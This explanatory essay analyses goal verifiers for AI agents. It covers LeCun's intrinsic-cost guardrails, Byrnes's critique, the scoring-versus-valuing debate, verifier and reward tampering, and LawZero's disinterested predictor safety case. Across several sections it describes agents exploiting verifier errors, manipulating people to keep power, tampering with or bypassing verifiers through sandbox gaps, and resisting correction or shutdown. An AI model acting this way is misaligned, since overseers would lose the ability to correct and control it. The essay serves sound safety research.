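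For a robot, the fixed terms might measure excessive force, dangerous heat or a low battery. LeCun also suggests terms that make human company and praise pleasant for the agent and human pain unpleasant. A term that assigns a high cost to dangerous situations, such as holding a dangerous tool, would act as a guardrail. LeCun requires that neither learning nor outside interference change the intrinsic cost, to keep the agent's behaviour from drifting.

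In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called for systems that are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning." In a Paris talk, transcribed in *AMI not AGI?* on the linguistics blog Language Log, he contrasts such systems with language models, whose safety depends on fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, makes bad outputs less likely, but an unusual prompt can still produce them. In LeCun's design, by contrast, the planner calculates the guardrail terms for every plan, whatever the prompt. This guarantees only that the chosen plan has a low predicted cost. Whether its real consequences are acceptable still depends on how well the terms are chosen and how accurate the prediction is.

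The meaning of a guardrail term can also change even if its formula stays the same. Suppose the term treats the 17th number of the latent state as the distance to the nearest person. If the encoder keeps learning, that number may come to represent something else, and the unchanged term will penalise the wrong thing. A builder could freeze the encoder, but then it couldn't learn to recognise new hazards.

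The weights on the guardrail terms are another weak point. In the 2022 paper, a module called the configurator prepares the agent for each task and can adjust the intrinsic cost. If it could set a guardrail's weight to zero, the guardrail would have no effect, even though the term itself was unchanged. The builder would have to keep those weights out of the configurator's control.

### LeCun's position in 2026

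LeCun still holds that goal-driven systems could check safety constraints before acting. He said so in Seoul on 12 October, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026), a Chinese news report. He admitted that building such systems would not be simple, but called it an engineering problem. He also said that it is hard to constrain a language model completely through fine-tuning alone.

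박 (2026), a Korean journalist at the same event, reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and in separate fields, so he thinks a system able to dominate humanity can't appear suddenly. Gradual progress would let builders retest the verifier against each new agent. But this works only if they do retest and the first failures are small enough to recover from.

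LeCun applies the same reasoning to recent accidents. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about several incidents with AI agents. In one of them, in July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

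If that diagnosis is right, two of the premises failed together, because the instructions didn't express everything the developers wanted and the agents could get around the barrier. Better engineering might have prevented both failures, but a leading developer with strong reasons to prevent them had not done so.

LeCun also expects people to stay in charge of systems more capable than themselves. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he compares future AI systems to research assistants who may be better than their boss at solving individual problems but still work on what the boss chooses. The comparison describes who sets the goal, but it doesn't show that the agent's score will express that goal correctly.

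### Nobody knows what to write in the module

Byrnes accepts that LeCun's architecture might lead to controllable AI, but only if someone works out exactly what the intrinsic cost should contain, which the 2022 paper barely discusses.

Some of the suggested terms could lead an agent to resist human control. An agent with a cost for a low battery has a reason to make sure it can always recharge. If it predicts that people may refuse to recharge it, it can lower its expected cost by manipulating them or securing its own power supply. Terms for pain and curiosity give it similar reasons to gain control over its situation. Safety researchers call this instrumental convergence, because the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, are useful for very different goals.

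Deleting those three terms wouldn't solve the problem. The agent may need curiosity to learn, and a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell also gives it reasons to acquire resources.

LeCun's terms for kindness should have the opposite effect, but the paper describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes guesses at an implementation. In his version, people rate video frames from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are happy, whether someone is praising the robot and whether anyone is in pain. A network learns to predict a weighted average of these ratings, and the builder then freezes the network and puts it in the module.

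An agent could then score extremely well by strapping people to beds and keeping them on heroin, so that they feel no pain and thank it constantly. Byrnes sees no strong reason to believe that the agent wouldn't do something like this, though he doesn't claim that it certainly would.

Even with better ratings, both parts of the module would have to handle situations unlike those they learned from. The frozen network learned from labelled frames but has to score whatever the agent later sees or imagines. In one of Byrnes's examples, an agent that edits films discovers that certain textures make the network's score jump, so it fills its films with them. The critic, which learned from costs the agent had already experienced, has to estimate the cost of entirely new plans.

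In both cases, the agent's own search selects the inputs on which the module fails. Freezing the network stops it drifting but leaves these errors in place.

Byrnes's objection matters most for broad aims like kindness. Engineers can specify a limit on a robot's gripping force, measure the force and test the limit, much as chemical engineers did with temperature. A highly capable agent could also do harm that no sensor measures, for example by misleading its operators, and nobody has a reliable formula for such harm. LeCun may be right that this is an engineering problem. Byrnes, who works on it full-time, says nobody knows for sure whether it has a solution, and argues that developers should find one before continuing with the rest of the agent.

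### Seeking a high score or what it stands for

In 2022, AI safety researchers debated a more basic objection, which applies even to a very good scoring function. An agent that aims only to find a plan with a high evaluation isn't aiming at the thing being evaluated. Suppose an evaluator estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce. A plan that makes the evaluator wrongly predict a billion diamonds will score higher than one it correctly predicts will produce a thousand.

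Two imagined children illustrate the difference. One wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well, while the other wants to work hard and behave well. At first they act alike, but the first child gradually learns the quirks in his mother's ratings. Perhaps she is attracted to the gym teacher and, without noticing, rates plans slightly higher if they involve spending time near him. The child then puts less effort into schoolwork and spends more time around the gym.

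If this child became far more intelligent than his mother, he might find an argument so persuasive that she would give top marks to any plan that included it. The other child could think of the same argument, but it wouldn't help him work hard, so he has no reason to look for it.

The first child can look for flaws in his own mental model of his mother without deceiving the real one, just as a planner can look for flaws in a score it calculates internally. Protecting the verifier's code from tampering therefore doesn't answer the objection. The objection also doesn't apply to every use of ratings in training, because a child praised for hard work may come to value the work itself.

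A simpler goal doesn't remove the difficulty. People know what it means to pick five flowers, but a wide enough search might still find a plan that fools a judge into seeing five flowers. A score that gives 1 to one exact sequence of actions and 0 to all others would leave nothing to exploit, but whoever wrote it would already have to know the right plan, so the agent's planning ability would be wasted.

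A more intelligent evaluator may not be enough either. Checking a plan is often easier than inventing one, but it may not be when the agent knows how the evaluator works and designs the plan to fool it. The Go experiments support this concern, since an adversary that lost to amateurs could exploit KataGo's superhuman evaluations.

Some existing planners, such as the cross-entropy method on the Wall task, already behave like the first child, though without any intention to deceive. For a highly capable agent, safety depends heavily on whether its builders also make the score its only aim.

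### Instilled values and short lists of plans

The alternative is to train an agent that values diamonds themselves. Critics in the same debate replied that such training could also instill the wrong value. If people reward the agent for producing pictures of diamonds because they mistake them for real ones, the agent may learn to value the pictures, and a capable agent would pursue them as effectively as it would real diamonds. Similarly, a child might learn to value difficulty instead of hard work, and enrol in harder and harder courses while his grades fall.

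Supporters of the objection answered that these mistakes are different. An agent with slightly wrong values has no reason to make them worse, and it will try to avoid fooling itself about whether it has achieved them. An agent that seeks high ratings looks for rating errors. This difference is real, but an agent with slightly wrong values may still produce a bad result, such as a warehouse full of pictures of diamonds for people who wanted diamonds.

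Another suggestion was that sensible agents don't search every possible plan. Someone deciding how to spend an afternoon may think of three options and pick the best, and a small error in judging them does little damage. A short list like this limits harm if the options come from a model that imitates careful people, for the same reason that a quantilizer does. But it gives no protection if a powerful search produced the options using the same score the agent uses to choose among them.

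An agent can also use a score without treating a high score as its only aim. The score has two parts, a prediction of what the plan will cause and a rating of that outcome. Suppose a plan's predicted outcome gets a rating of 50, but a second test would show that its real outcome deserves only 1. An agent that wants the real outcome to rate highly would run the test and drop the plan, while an agent that seeks a high score would have no reason to run it.

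Builders can move a planner toward caring about real outcomes by using independent models and fresh observations. But if a check becomes part of the score, the search can exploit it too, as Tian and colleagues found when they extended their search. An agent that cares about real outcomes can also rate them badly. In Byrnes's example, the people on heroin are real, and the rating is at fault.

Another advantage of a separate verifier over instilled values is that people can change it after training. It can also account for people's uncertainty about what they want. If they haven't decided whether they prefer diamonds or sapphires, it can give higher scores to plans that help them decide before the agent makes either.

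A verifier can make errors and still keep a highly capable agent safe, as long as the agent can't find and exploit them. That may be achievable, but nobody can test whether an agent that doesn't exist yet could exploit a verifier's errors.

The objection is therefore a strong reason not to let an unrestricted search maximise a single fallible score. It is weaker against using the verifier only to veto plans that an agent proposes for reasons other than scoring well. An agent that wants to finish a job gains nothing by fooling the verifier until the verifier rejects its preferred plan. If the system then lets the agent keep trying, the agent does gain by fooling the verifier, and the problem returns.

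### Tampering with the verifier

An agent can exploit an error in the verifier without changing it, or it can tamper with the verifier, the information it receives, or the equipment that enforces its verdict. The agent's incentive to change the verifier depends partly on whether the original or the altered version scores the simulated future.

Suppose that a plan would alter the verifier halfway through. The planner could add up the scores that the verifier would output at each future step, or it could apply the present verifier to every step:

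$$\sum_t V_t(\hat{s}_t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_t V_0(\hat{s}_t)$$

Here $V_t$ is the verifier as it will be at step $t$, and $V_0$ is the current verifier. The table applies both rules to a cleaning robot, with invented scores for the final state.

| Plan | Score from the future verifier | Score from the present verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy the room | 8 | 8 |
| Leave the mess and make the verifier output 100 | 100 | 2 |
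| Leave the mess and put a picture of a tidy room in front of the camera | 9 | 9 |

If the future verifier scores the robot's plans, the robot does best by rewriting it. Using the present verifier instead removes that gain, because the present verifier still gives the messy room a 2. Tom Everitt and colleagues analysed this remedy in 2019 in work on reward tampering, the same problem in reinforcement learning.

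The remedy doesn't help if the verifier scores the predicted camera image, because both versions then give the fake room a 9, as with the fake diamond in the vault.

Scoring with the current verifier can also make the agent resist correction. Suppose people plan to fix a flaw in the verifier next week. If the planner predicts that the agent will behave differently after the fix, the current verifier may give that future a low score, which gives the agent a reason to prevent the fix.

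Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that plan as if they would keep pursuing their current objective, even if it were changed. Such an agent does not have this reason to prevent the repair. A planner that scores fixed lists of actions is similar, because it assumes that the agent will carry out the listed actions even if someone changes the verifier. But if its world model predicts that switching the agent off would stop those actions, plans that avoid shutdown may score better.

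An agent with no reason to tamper with its verifier might still damage it. For example, if the score places no value on the verifier's files, the agent might delete them to free disk space. The builder therefore also needs ordinary security, such as running the verifier on a separate machine that the agent can't write to. LeCun's rule that nothing may modify the intrinsic cost has a similar purpose, but taken literally, it would also stop people from correcting mistakes. A more sensible rule would let authorised people change the module and prevent the agent from doing so.

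An agent can also bypass the verifier by acting through a route the verifier doesn't check, such as a gap in a sandbox. The current verifier will penalise this only if it predicts some harm or has a specific term for unchecked actions. Better security can close known gaps, but an agent that is good at hacking may find others.

### LawZero's predictor with no stake in the outcome

A verifier may have to be highly capable itself to understand a highly capable agent's plans. A verifier with its own goals could approve a harmful plan because the outcome suited those goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026 by the Montreal nonprofit LawZero, presents a safety case for a predictor meant to have no such goals.

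The predictor estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language, such as "this action will cause a power cut", is true. Its estimate should be close to the Bayesian posterior given its data. It can answer directly or average over possible explanations, which a second component proposes in words that people can read.

Language models normally learn by imitating text, much of which people wrote in pursuit of their own goals. LawZero's design avoids this by changing the form of the training data. If a company's brochure says that a bridge is safe, the data record that this claim appeared in the brochure. The predictor must then treat "the bridge is safe" as an unknown that may help explain the claim. Only things like direct measurements and proofs enter the data as facts.

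People can therefore ask about the bridge itself instead of what someone would say about it. This distinction is much like the one between the direct translator and the human simulator in the vault problem. Bengio and colleagues set requirements for this data conversion but don't provide an algorithm. They also say their design only partly solves the vault problem, because the predictor might have internal information that it can't express in words.

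The training method must also satisfy consequence invariance, which means that developers train the predictor only to explain a fixed set of data. They may not reward it, or choose between saved versions of it, according to what happened after people used its answers. If its forecast of a bank failure causes a bank run, developers may not reward the predictor for being right. The bank run may appear in later training data, but only as an ordinary observation. The condition rules out training the predictor on people's approval, a common method for current language models.

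When a forecast can affect its own truth, more than one forecast may be consistent. For example, a forecast of either a 5% or a 90% chance of failure might prove accurate once people had reacted to it. In such cases, separate code, rather than the predictor, chooses between the consistent forecasts by explicit rules that people can inspect.

The same code applies a guardrail. It blocks an answer or action that raises the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold $\alpha$, compared with doing nothing:

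$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of harm if the system acts, and $p_0$ is the probability if it doesn't. The extra risk this allows depends on the background risk, $p_0$. A threshold that allows an increase from 0.1% to at most 1% also allows one from 10% to about 53%. A builder who wants to limit the total number of accidents would need a separate limit on $p$.

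### How the safety case works

Bengio and colleagues ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would make a specified harm too probable despite the guardrail. They consider only harms that a single ordinary mistake is unlikely to cause. To let such a harm through, the predictor would have to underestimate the risk in many related answers, or by a very large amount. They argue that few possible predictors would do this by chance, and that training has no reason to favour those few. Their bound is

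$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

Possible predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C$ is the most that training can multiply this share. With illustrative values of one in a billion for $R$ and 1,000 for $C$, the probability is at most one in a million. If $C$ is instead 100 million, the bound is 10%. The safety case includes arguments that $R$ and $C$ are small, but no measurements of them for a working system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the work, says the team has proposed experiments to test the safety case's assumptions.

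The argument that $R$ is small depends on how errors combine. If a harm required 30 wrong answers, each with an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 30 would be $10^{-60}$. But a predictor that fails to recognise one type of hazard could get all 30 wrong for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues intend their argument to cover such patterns, whether they come from hidden goals or ordinary errors. $R$ therefore has to include predictors that make many errors for one shared reason, and it is harder to argue that these are rare than that predictors with secret plans are.

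The safety case also requires that the guardrail be good enough that a predictor with exactly the right posterior would be safe, and that nobody has selected the data or the prior to steer the answers. It measures safety against the posterior, not the truth, so it doesn't show that the data contain enough information to recognise a hazard. The earlier Bayesian bounds on harm have a similar limitation.

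Bengio and colleagues exclude from their result deliberate misuse by people, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and interactions between several predictors. They also exclude the safety of agents that use the predictor as a component. LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

The most serious exclusion for a goal verifier is adversarial queries, which are questions chosen to make the predictor fail. A planner that searches for plans with low predicted risk can produce such questions without any hostile intent, because its search favours plans whose risk the predictor underestimates.

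The safety case gives reasons to expect that the predictor won't help an agent deceive people, but it doesn't rule out the agent finding plans whose risk the predictor underestimates. It therefore doesn't establish the claim, made by a LawZero director quoted in the announcement, that the system is "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems".
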